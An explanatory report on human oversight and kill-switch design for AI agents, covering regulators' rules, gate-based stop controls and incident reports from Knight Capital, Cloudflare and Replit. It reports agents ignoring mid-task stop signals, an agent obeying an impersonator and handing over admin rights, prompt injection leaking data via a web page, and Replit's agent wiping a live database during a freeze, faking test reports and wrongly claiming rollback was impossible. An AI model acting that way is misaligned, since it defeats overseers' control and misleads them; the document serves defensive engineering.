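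The EU's requirement, in Article 26, refers to people rather than functions. It requires that they have authority and support, which partly answers the criticism that overseers take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. However, these overseers don't have to own the system, and a company can appoint several. A company that wants one owner for each deployment therefore has to justify that choice on other grounds, such as responding faster to an alarm.

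The 2011 guidance also gave a good reason not to leave oversight entirely to the model's owner. The Federal Reserve observed that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may believe the risk is low simply because the results look favourable. A sales manager might question a model that turned away good customers but not one that approved too many bad ones. The Federal Reserve therefore wanted banks to seek criticism from outside the business that used the model, and to give control staff the authority to restrict the model.

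### What a yearly review can do

With only a yearly review, the retailer's fault would cause 36,500 extra wrong refunds on average, even if the review was certain to find it. The American agencies also asked for ongoing monitoring in their 2011 guidance, so they never intended the yearly review to catch such faults alone.

The guidance asked banks to repeat this "ongoing" monitoring "periodically" rather than continuously, at a frequency that suited the model, the available data and the size of the risk. A bank could have followed the guidance and checked its model only once a month, but the retailer's fault would then cause over ten times as many extra wrong refunds as with a daily sample.

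The Indian draft asked for a yearly review of each model's risk rating, which is different from checking the model's accuracy. A lender could complete this review every year, confirming that its support agent was high-risk, without checking any of the agent's answers. The draft let each firm decide how often to validate its models, but it also called for validation after changes and other triggers, and a material change would restart the approval process. Validation after a change is more useful than a fixed date for catching faults that begin with an update.

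The RBI's draft was stricter about models that nobody can fully explain, a description that fits large language models. For these models, the RBI listed extra controls, including continuous monitoring, frequent validation and limits on use. This is the clearest support for continuous monitoring in any of the four texts. The reasoning seems to be that a lender that can't predict how a model will behave should watch what it does.

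Some of the most practical advice on monitoring is in the 2011 guidance, which told banks to track *overrides*, the cases in which staff ignore, change or reverse a model's output. A high rate of overrides often means that the model needs revision. The retailer could count how many of the agent's refund decisions its staff reverse each week, which would take almost no extra work because they already record the reversals. The count would be a weak signal on its own, though, since staff can only reverse the mistakes they notice.

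The guidance also covered models whose outcomes take a long time to arrive. Banks were to track "early warning" measures soon after launch, but still compare predictions with outcomes once enough time had passed. Solozobov's tests on card fraud support doing both.

The Indian draft gave lenders up to three months after a validation ended to present the report to the board's risk committee or its delegate. It did not require them to wait for the committee before fixing a fault, but if only the committee can stop a model, a company could keep running one with a known fault for up to three months.

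### Who has the power to stop a model

The 2011 American guidance gave people the authority to stop a model, with no mention of a switch. Control staff were to have the power to restrict a model's use, and a model with serious deficiencies was to be out of use or under very tight constraints until the bank had resolved them. This made sense for a credit model that recalculated its scores overnight, because a manager could tell staff not to use them. But an agent that pays refunds throughout the night needs a control that can stop it without waiting for people to meet.

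The Indian draft specified kill switches but was less clear about who could use them. It listed them alongside human oversight of decisions and periodic human review of outputs, a sensible grouping because a switch is useless if nobody notices the fault. Overseers were to have enough expertise to "challenge, override, or escalate" problems, but the draft did not connect them to the model owner. A lender could name its head of lending as the owner and give the kill switch to an engineer in another department who had no contact with the owner.

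The EU comes closest to linking the stop control to a person, because the provider must make it possible to stop a high-risk system and the deployer must give someone the authority to oversee it. A company still has to write down who can stop the system outside working hours and whether that person needs permission.

The RBI also wanted lenders to consider automation bias, over-reliance and "decision fatigue", and the EU wants overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since teaching students about these errors only partly helped in the flight simulator. Neither text limits how many decisions one person can approve in a day.

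One paragraph of the Indian draft could help with this. It asked lenders to review their oversight regularly, including interventions, overrides, incidents and near misses, and to strengthen it based on experience. If the retailer did this, it might find that its approvers rejected 2% of refunds in the morning and almost none in the late afternoon. That would be a reason to look at their workload, though the afternoon refunds might also have been easier to approve.

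### Fallbacks and the option of a person

The rules cover monitoring a model in more detail than replacing it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve advised banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable or the vendor could no longer support it. It also advised them to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house, in case the vendor went out of business or either side ended the contract. The 2026 guidance has no equivalent advice on vendors.

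The Indian draft went further by calling for lenders to plan for a model that still runs but performs worse than before. A company may not think of poor performance as a disruption. The retailer's agent was available all day when its wrong refunds tripled, so a plan that covered only outages would not have taken effect. The draft put these plans inside the lender's general continuity plan and listed manual work, a substitute model and back-up arrangements as possible fallbacks.

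It also wanted customers to be able to switch to a person on request. This would protect customers whose problems the agent had misunderstood, even if the agent would never have passed them to staff itself. It would also oblige lenders to keep some trained employees, who could help when the agent was off. But the draft set no maximum waiting time or minimum staffing level, so a lender with one employee and a three-hour queue would technically meet the requirement.

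Under the EU AI Act, back-up plans are one way a provider can make a high-risk system robust. The Act doesn't set out a fallback for each deployer, so a business that buys such a system still has to decide how its customers will get an answer when it stops.

### Responsibility for a rented model

The American and Indian regulators largely agree on rented models. A bank or lender remains responsible for how it uses another company's model, and should test that model on its own results even if the provider has already tested it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve also expected vendors to monitor their products and share the findings with clients. The 2026 guidance still advises monitoring vendor models and checking their outcomes.

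The Indian draft applied this to modern AI services. It warned lenders about depending on a few providers and about models behaving differently after a provider updates them. Contracts were to include enough documentation to validate the model, a right to audit the provider, and arrangements for continuity and exit. These are sensible terms, but a small lender has little chance of negotiating them with a large AI company.

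The final guidance is more realistic because it lets firms adjust their contract requirements when a provider won't share information. According to Kumari, firms can validate a model in other ways, such as testing its outputs against set benchmarks or checking whether they are stable. A lender could do this without seeing inside the model, for example by giving it the same 500 past customer questions every week and comparing its answers with those the lender's staff had approved.

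The 2011 guidance also suggested running the old and new versions of a model side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, the bank would probably have to change it further before using it. The retailer could run the same test on a day's refund requests if the provider kept the old version available for a while, which would be worth asking for in the contract.

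Holding a company responsible for a model it can't inspect is fairer than it may seem, because the company can refuse to buy the model or use it only for harmless tasks, choices an individual overseer often lacks. The RBI gave limited use as one response to missing information. For instance, if the retailer's provider won't announce its updates, the retailer can let the agent pay small refunds and send every large one to a member of staff.

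## How a kill switch for an AI agent is designed

Regulators want companies to be able to stop an AI model but mostly leave the design of the switch to each company. Security agencies and engineers give more practical advice. On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on AI agents after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants companies to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately and warns that this may take more than ending the agent's own program.

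The NCSC based its advice on its own research and experiments, and expects formal guidance to replace this version. The advice is expert judgement, not a measurement of how often each design works. But a company can check much of it directly by triggering its own kill switch and seeing what activity continues.

### Keeping the switch outside the model

The simplest way to stop an agent would be with an instruction. The retailer could tell its agent to pay no refunds after receiving a certain message, but the stop would then depend on the model processing the message and following the instruction.

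*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether agents obey a stop signal sent in the middle of a task. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time and GPT-4o-mini never did. When the researchers relied on the agent's cooperation, 23% of runs stopped. When separate software intercepted the agent's actions, all 120 runs stopped, which is unsurprising because the software blocked every action whatever the model decided. Both models are old, and newer ones may comply more often.

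Some agents in the experiment obeyed the stop command, so it doesn't support the stronger claim in a kill switch guide from the technology publisher TechTarget that an agent will ignore such a command if it can. But because obedience varies between models, a company can't rely on it, especially when its provider can replace the model.

An agent may also obey the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights.

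Engineers therefore put the switch between the agent and its tools, in an ordinary program often called a gate or gateway. At the retailer, the agent would send the gate a request to refund $30 on an order. The gate would check that refunds are switched on and that the request is within the agent's limits. If so, it would use its own *credentials* (the passwords and digital keys that give access to a service) to tell the payment system to issue the refund, and it would record what it did. The agent would never hold those credentials, so it couldn't pay anyone while refunds were switched off.

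*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the gate creates a short-lived credential for each action after checking that nobody has withdrawn permission. The gate also has to compare the details of each action with what somebody approved. *KedgeFlow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to take a test machine out of service and tries to use it on a live database. Similarly, approval for a $20 refund should not allow a $200 refund.

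These checks must happen before every action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, including the NCSC, describes a hypothetical support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over one of its components, and the agent keeps using sensitive account functions because it relies on the old permission decisions. If the retailer's agent worked this way, it could keep paying refunds after the owner had switched them off.

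The gate also needs a rule for when it can't read the switch's setting, perhaps because of a network fault. TechTarget recommends that the agent then move to a locked or limited mode. This is sensible for refunds, although some network faults will stop refunds when nothing is wrong with the agent. An agent that only gives out shop opening hours could safely carry on. The retailer must also protect the gate, since anyone who took it over could pay refunds at will.

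### From one tool to the whole agent

A *scoped stop* is limited to one function, tool, customer group or region. The retailer could build several, along with ways to stop the whole agent:

| Stop | Effect at the retailer | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a limit | Refunds above $20 go to staff | Pay small refunds and answer questions |
| Disable one tool | No refunds | Answer questions and change orders |
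| Make the agent read-only | No changes to orders or accounts | Look up orders and answer questions |
| Stop one customer group | No service for furniture customers | Serve everyone else |
| Pause everything | Conversations and actions wait where they are | Nothing until staff resume it |
| Revoke credentials | The order and payment systems reject the agent | Give general answers |
| Cut network and model access | The agent can't reach any system or the model | Nothing |

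If a support agent pays refunds outside company policy, TechTarget advises disabling it, revoking its tools and halting its current conversations. This would be excessive in the retailer's case, because blocking refunds alone would stop the loss. A full shutdown makes more sense if an attacker may be controlling the agent, since the attacker could switch to another tool.

Making an agent read-only may also not be enough. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that an agent can leak private data even if it has no permission to change anything. A malicious web page can contain instructions for the agent to include the data in the next web address it visits.

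To stop a leak, the company has to restrict the agent's network access. Heaton describes the NCSC's four levels of access: the unrestricted internet, a list of approved destinations, the model's service alone, and nothing outside. At the last level, the model has to run inside the closed environment, which a retailer that rents its model probably can't arrange. The retailer can still cut the agent off completely in an emergency.

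AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also lists restoring an earlier stable version among its emergency measures. This may repair the fault, but it can take hours, so the retailer should block refunds first and then restore the old version.

### What keeps running after a stop

Ending the agent's program may not stop all of its work. The retailer probably runs many copies of the agent at once to hold 10,000 conversations a day. The system that manages them may treat a stopped copy as a crash and start a new one. Some agents also create other agents to handle parts of a task, and these may keep running after the original stops.

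*The Law of Stop* notes that a deployed agent usually consists of several programs, including one that drives the model, connectors to its tools, and the services those tools use. The NCSC therefore advises companies to have controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between agents and the model. A copy of the agent that restarted would then be unable to do anything.

The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems. If the support agent shared an account with the retailer's invoice software, revoking the account would stop both, so the owner might hesitate to revoke it.

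Some services accept a revoked credential until it expires. After the update the agent pays about 1,200 refunds a day, or 50 an hour if they are spread evenly. It could therefore pay up to 50 more refunds after the stop if its credentials last an hour, or about four if they last five minutes. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the security specialist Jim Sherlock recommends time-limited credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

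TechTarget says a stop should take effect within fractions of a second. That speed matters for an agent that makes thousands of trades a minute, but the retailer's agent pays less than one refund a minute, so a ten-second delay would be fine. The retailer would do better to focus on finding every route by which the agent can pay.

### Actions already under way

An *in-flight action* is one that the agent has started and that other systems may still complete after the agent stops. Suppose the agent requests a refund and the owner presses the switch a second later. The request may already be in the payment system's queue, where shutting down the agent won't cancel it.

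*Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop controls in several software frameworks for building agents. In some tests, an action from a cancelled run still took effect after the framework had confirmed the cancellation. In others, an action finished after the framework had reported a timeout. The tests used no AI model, so these faults lie in the surrounding software, and a better-behaved model would not fix them. The remedy was an external gate that every action had to pass through. When the agent paused for approval, the gate also held any parallel actions, and a rejected request had no effect.

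A gate can't reverse what it has already released, so the company also needs a transaction log. The retailer could give every refund a unique number and record whether the agent has requested it, the gate has released it, the payment system has sent it and the customer has received it. After a stop, staff can cancel refunds that are still waiting and ask the payment company to stop those on their way. For the rest, they have to decide whether to ask for the money back, since recovering $10 from a customer who did nothing wrong may cost more than it is worth.

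The unique number also prevents double payments. *Stop Means Stop* found that when a paused run resumed, an action from before the pause could happen twice. If the payment system rejects any number it has already received, the customer gets only one refund.

The retailer could make refunds easier to cancel by holding each one for two hours before sending it. When the owner stopped the agent, about 100 refunds would still be waiting, and about 25 of them would be wrong. A hold helps most with sudden faults that staff notice quickly. The daily sample takes 1.2 days on average to reveal the retailer's fault, so a two-hour hold would prevent only about 17 of the 240 extra wrong refunds.

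Some actions can't be reversed. If an agent shows a customer another customer's address, for example, the retailer can't undo the disclosure. Companies need to require approval before an agent takes such an action. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

### Limits, thresholds and circuit breakers

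A person may take minutes or hours to respond to an alarm, so companies also let software stop an agent. The simplest automatic trigger is a hard limit. For example, the gate could block any refund above $50 and, after 100 refunds in an hour, block all others until the next hour. The agent normally pays about 42 refunds an hour, so the hourly limit would rarely interrupt normal service, although the retailer might need to raise it during a sale.

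If an attacker persuaded the agent to pay a refund in every conversation, the agent would try to pay about 417 refunds an hour. The gate would allow only 100, so the retailer could lose at most $5,000 an hour. But the hard limit would not catch the fault that followed the update, because 50 refunds an hour is well within it.

An error threshold can catch faults that stay within the limits. The gate could check each refund against the order record and count those where the item was outside the returns period or the customer had already received the money. If more than ten of the last 100 refunds failed either check, the gate would block refunds. It would still miss errors that the record doesn't show, such as a refund for damage that never happened.

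Software engineers often build such thresholds as a *circuit breaker*. The name comes from the electrical device, and so do the names of its states, which can be confusing because "closed" means that everything is working:

- **Closed:** requests pass through while the software counts failures.
- **Open:** failures have reached the threshold, so the software refuses all requests for a set time.
- **Half-open:** the software lets a few requests through as a test. If they succeed, the breaker closes again, and if they fail, it reopens.

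Engineers developed this pattern for services that are overloaded or temporarily unavailable, which often recover by themselves. If the retailer's payment service stops responding, the breaker can open for a minute and then try again without involving a person. But a model that has started paying the wrong customers will probably still be doing so a minute later, so for that kind of fault a person should decide when to start the test.

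TechTarget describes a circuit breaker as narrower than a hard stop, which shuts down the whole agent. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Both leave the company to decide which faults justify acting before a person has reviewed them.

### When software should stop the agent without asking

An automatic stop is worthwhile when it costs less, on average, than waiting for a person. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that a stop would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the stop. Waiting costs p × L on average. Stopping costs C whether or not the fault is real, so the software should stop the agent when:

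p × L > C

Subtracting p × C from both sides gives:

p × (L − C) > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the chance of a real fault times the harm avoided, net of the disruption the stop causes. The right side is the chance of a false alarm times the harm a needless stop causes.

The retailer's fault causes 200 extra wrong refunds a day at $20 each, or about $167 an hour. If holding a refund for staff to check costs $1, including the customer's annoyance, holding all of them costs about $42 an hour. About half of the alarms are false in the company with 200 deployments. With p at 0.5, the expected saving from stopping real faults is $62 an hour after the cost of holding refunds, and the expected cost of false alarms is $21 an hour, so the software should hold refunds without asking.

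Turning the whole agent off is far more expensive. An employee who costs $240 a day handles 50 conversations, or $4.80 each. Having staff handle the agent's 8,000 conversations a day would therefore cost $1,600 an hour, even if the retailer could find enough people.

| Fault | Stop | Loss prevented per hour | Cost of the stop per hour | Chance of a real fault needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong refunds | Hold refunds | $167 | $42 | 25% |
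| Extra wrong refunds | Turn the agent off | $167 | $1,600 | Never worthwhile |
| Minor leak of customer data | Turn the agent off | $2,000 | $1,600 | 80% |
| Serious leak of customer data | Turn the agent off | $20,000 | $1,600 | 8% |

The losses from leaks are invented, but they show why a full stop may have to wait for the owner. If an alarm about a minor leak has a 50% chance of being real, it falls short of the 80% needed to justify turning the agent off. If the owner can read the suspicious conversations within 15 minutes, waiting that long costs $250 on average, while turning the agent off for the same time costs $400. If the leak could be serious, the software should turn the agent off at once and let the owner restart it.

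The even chance is an average over all alarms, and the retailer can estimate the chance for each alarm more precisely from the number of errors in the sample. If each deployment has two faults a year that triple its error rate, an alarm with exactly 12 errors has about a 14% chance of being real. With 13 errors the chance is 34%, and with 14 it is 61%. The software could therefore alert the owner at 12 errors and hold refunds automatically from 13. On the day after an update, it should act on fewer errors. If one update in ten causes such a fault, 12 errors mean a 74% chance that the latest update caused one.

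The NCSC takes a similar approach to automating cyber defence, where a hasty response can also disrupt a business. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky ones. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that it is hard to prove that an action is "low risk". Even holding refunds might have side effects, for instance if the retailer's system won't cancel an order until the refund has gone through.

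The rule also depends on estimates of harm, which are least reliable for rare and serious faults. It treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a small loss that is certain, but a company might not survive the huge loss. If an error could bankrupt the company or injure somebody, the company should stop the agent on weaker evidence than the rule requires.

### Faults that nobody anticipated

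Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that kill switches will work well for agents. A switch that responds to certain events requires somebody to anticipate and specify those events, which is often impossible when an agent acts by itself in new situations. Returning to a safe earlier state may also be impossible after an irreversible action. They add that close oversight is expensive and can remove an agent's main advantage, which is that it works without supervision.

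A strong objection to relying on a list of triggers is that the list can omit problems nobody anticipated. A retailer might write rules for duplicate refunds and late returns but never think of an agent that promises customers free furniture. A person could still press the switch for any reason, but only after noticing the problem.

Limits on permissions need much less foresight. A gate that refuses refunds above $50 will do so whether the request results from a bad update, an attacker or something nobody has imagined. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends setting constraints that an agent cannot override and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses using controls outside the generative model to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum, as one of the challenges of complying with EU law.

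The reply has limits, because somebody still has to know which permissions are dangerous, and an agent can do harm with permissions it needs. The retailer's 200 extra wrong refunds a day were all small enough to pass. An agent can also promise free furniture using only its permission to write to customers. Permission limits reduce the worst possible loss from an unexpected fault, but the company still needs monitoring and people who read conversations to find the faults those limits don't block.

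Some new faults also give warning. *The Law of Stop* cites research on agents that drifted towards a violation through small, sensible-looking steps. A simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps in advance, though this may not hold for other kinds of fault. After such a warning, a gate could ask for approval before the agent's next action.

### Who may press the switch

The NCSC told companies in May 2026 to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The retailer could let more people use the cheaper stops. Any of the 40 staff who take over conversations could hold refunds, since a needless hold costs $42 an hour and they may be the first to see a problem. The owner, the deputy and whoever is on duty could turn the whole agent off without asking anyone else.

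IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should control the kill switch when a company buys software with built-in AI. It is safer for both to have one. The vendor may discover a fault that affects all its customers, but it won't necessarily know that one retailer's refunds have gone wrong. A retailer with its own gate can block those refunds without the vendor's help. If the retailer buys a finished agent instead, Heaton suggests asking the vendor how to turn the agent off, what it logs and whether it can have its own identity.

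A company's kill switch also works only within its own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that some failures arise between the agents of different organisations, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. If the retailer's agent has sent a claim to a delivery company's agent, the retailer can stop further claims but has to ask the delivery company to cancel the one already sent.

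The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The retailer could let its agent answer questions all night but hold refunds until morning for the first few months. Once the agent issues refunds at night, somebody on duty needs to be able to use the switch from home. The company with 200 deployments gets about two alarms a day, so one shared rota would probably be enough.

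A switch that many people can reach is open to misuse. A disgruntled employee could turn off the agent during a sale, or someone could phone a junior colleague and pretend to be the owner. The switch should require a secure login and notify several people whenever anyone uses it. Requiring two people to approve a full stop would make misuse harder but could delay the stop by an hour in the middle of the night. It seems better to let one person stop the agent and require two to restart it.

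Outsiders can also misuse automatic triggers. If ten failed checks in 100 refunds open the circuit breaker, a group of fraudsters could submit enough bad claims to block refunds for everyone. The retailer could reduce this risk by counting each customer only once and blocking a suspicious group before blocking all customers.

After a shutdown, the company will want to know who pressed the switch, when and why. The NCSC recommends protecting logs so that nobody can alter them, where possible, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping agents from writing to them. Otherwise a faulty or compromised agent could erase the evidence.

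### Restarting the agent

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it, because an agent that restarts too soon may repeat the fault. Before the retailer restores refunds, someone should find the cause or go back to a version that worked, and staff should deal with every refund still in the queue. If they skip the queue, the agent may resume by paying the wrong refunds they stopped.

The retailer can then run a half-open test in which the agent prepares refunds and a person checks each one before release. The test needs enough refunds to distinguish the agent's normal error rate of about 10% from the 25% seen after the update. If the retailer tried 20 refunds and accepted up to three errors, it would return a faulty agent to service 23% of the time. With 100 refunds and up to 16 errors, it would return a faulty agent to service only about 2% of the time, and would reject a healthy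 one at about the same rate. A grader could check 100 refunds in about a fifth of a working day.

After a successful test, the retailer can restore refunds in stages, perhaps starting with those below $20. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing new agents' autonomy gradually in this way, and an agent that has just caused losses warrants at least as much caution.

### Testing the switch

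A kill switch can break without anyone noticing because it is rarely used. An engineer might connect a new tool directly to the payment system, bypassing the switch, or the switch might no longer work on an account that has been renamed. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdown drills on the running service to measure the response time and check that the company has revoked the agent's credentials.

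The retailer could test the switch with invented customers. A tester would request several refunds from the agent, press the switch while some were still queued, and then request more. The test would pass only if the new requests failed, the queued refunds stayed in the queue, and no copy of the agent restarted with working credentials. The tester should also measure the time from pressing the switch to the last payment. A dashboard message confirming the stop is poor evidence, given what *Stop Means Stop* found about cancelled runs.

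The people who use the kill switch need practice, even if the software has been tested. Once or twice a year, the retailer could run an unannounced drill at night and time how long the person on duty takes to find and use the right stop.

With monthly tests, a broken switch would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, by the same T/2 rule that applies to periodic reviews. Passing 12 tests in a row is limited evidence that the switch is reliable, because a switch that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. The retailer should therefore also test after every change to the agent's tools, accounts or payment system, when a new route around the gate is most likely to appear.

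## Incident reports: faults that ran on and stop controls that failed

Incident reports describe how stop controls behaved during unplanned faults, whereas a drill can only test faults that somebody has thought of. The most detailed reports come from regulators, courts and companies explaining an outage to their customers. Some of the incidents involved no AI, but the people responding faced the same decisions about who should act and what to switch off.

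### Knight Capital: unread emails and a harmful rollback

In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The software was conventional, but it acted on live accounts without human approval, much as an AI agent does. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

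Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. The new code should have replaced the old feature on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

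From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and could not detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly identify the source because the account held positions from several. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

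The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a limit that blocked orders would have taken effect within the first second. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

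Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so they began to make the same error as the eighth server. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The failed repair is another reason to block the harmful action before attempting a repair.

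### The rules Knight broke, and Europe's kill functionality

Knight broke the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply.

Knight's periodic reviews mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which fell short of certifying that the controls did comply. The chief executive did not notice this drafting error. Neither the reviews nor having a named person at the top exposed the missing control.

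Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and caused a smaller loss of nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A company that investigates an incident should therefore look for other places where the same control is missing.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

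European Union rules are more explicit about stop controls. Since 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. That would have helped Knight's staff find the source of the positions. But cancelling orders would not have reversed completed trades or stopped the router from sending new orders, so a firm also needs a control that blocks new orders.

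### Cloudflare, November 2025: three minutes to notice, three hours to fix

Cloudflare carries and protects internet traffic for many websites. One of its services uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the *features*, or traits of a request, that the model uses. Cloudflare replaces this file every few minutes to keep up with new bots.

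On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that produced the file began to return duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features but now had more than 200, the most that the software could accept. Instead of rejecting the file and keeping the old one, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline:

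| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | A workaround reduces the effect on two services |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the cause |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the system from producing new files |
| 14:30 | An older file restores most traffic |
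| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Monitoring worked well, but diagnosis took about two hours. Parts of the database still had the old permissions, so the system sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too, which made some staff more suspicious.

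Cloudflare promised more kill switches for individual features across its network. A switch for the bot detector could have avoided most of the 53 minutes between diagnosis and recovery. It would have avoided the two hours before that only if staff had tried it before they were sure of the cause. That is plausible, because their workaround at 13:05 reduced the harm half an hour before they were confident that the file was the cause. A switch that is quick and safe to use can therefore help staff diagnose a fault as well as stop it.

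Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no error pages, but the bot detector gave all their requests a score of zero. Those who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. A check that only tested whether the service was running would have missed this fault.

The fault also blocked some of the tools needed to deal with it. Customers who weren't already logged in often couldn't reach Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Cloudflare says in *Code Orange* (2026), its series of follow-up posts, that its own security systems also kept staff from tools they needed. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it gave them few tools.

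Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. A smaller company could make the same mistake. If its kill switch is on a page that staff reach through the same login system as the agent, one fault could disable both.

### Cloudflare, December 2025: the kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks later, a kill switch caused Cloudflare's next major outage. To protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request Cloudflare's security software could inspect. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic and they didn't need it at the time, so they turned it off.

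Cloudflare (2025) reports that its staff followed the written procedure when they used a kill switch designed to disable faulty security rules quickly. They had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that starts a further set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but a later step in the program failed when it tried to read the results of the further rules, which had not run. This error had been in the code for many years.

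The change reached every server within about a minute and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automatic alerts went off three minutes after the change, and engineers had reversed it and restored service after 25 minutes. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, describes Cloudflare as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

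A switch that has worked several times may therefore still fail when staff use it on something new. If the retailer tests only its block on refunds, it won't know what happens when it disables the tool for changing orders. The agent might keep telling customers that it has changed their delivery address. Each scoped stop needs its own test, which should also check what the agent tells customers afterwards.

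Cloudflare now introduces most internal settings gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. The new system can also handle the kind of setting that caused the December outage. A gradual rollout limits the damage from a faulty stop command but could delay one that works correctly. The retailer could easily accept such a delay. If it blocked refunds in a tenth of conversations for two minutes before blocking them everywhere, the agent would pay one or two more refunds than with an immediate stop. By contrast, two more minutes at Knight's average rate would have added nearly $300 million to its unwanted positions.

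### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody should change anything. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also had written instructions to make no changes without explicit permission. It still ran a command that wiped the app's live database. SaaStr counts 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles among the deleted data.

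Lemkin seems to have discovered the deletion only after it happened, when a kill switch could no longer have prevented it. Replit used a single database for testing and live data, although Lemkin had assumed there were two, and the agent could write to it. Neither the freeze nor the instruction file changed what the agent could do.

TechTarget reports that Lemkin had already complained on 17 July that the agent was inventing data and giving false test reports. A company that sees such behaviour should restrict the agent's access straight away, even if it hasn't yet caused serious damage.

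The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback included database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on this. Staff should therefore never rely on an agent's account of whether they can undo its mistake.

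Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began separating test and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is the most important change, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and The Register reports that the agent broke it within seconds.

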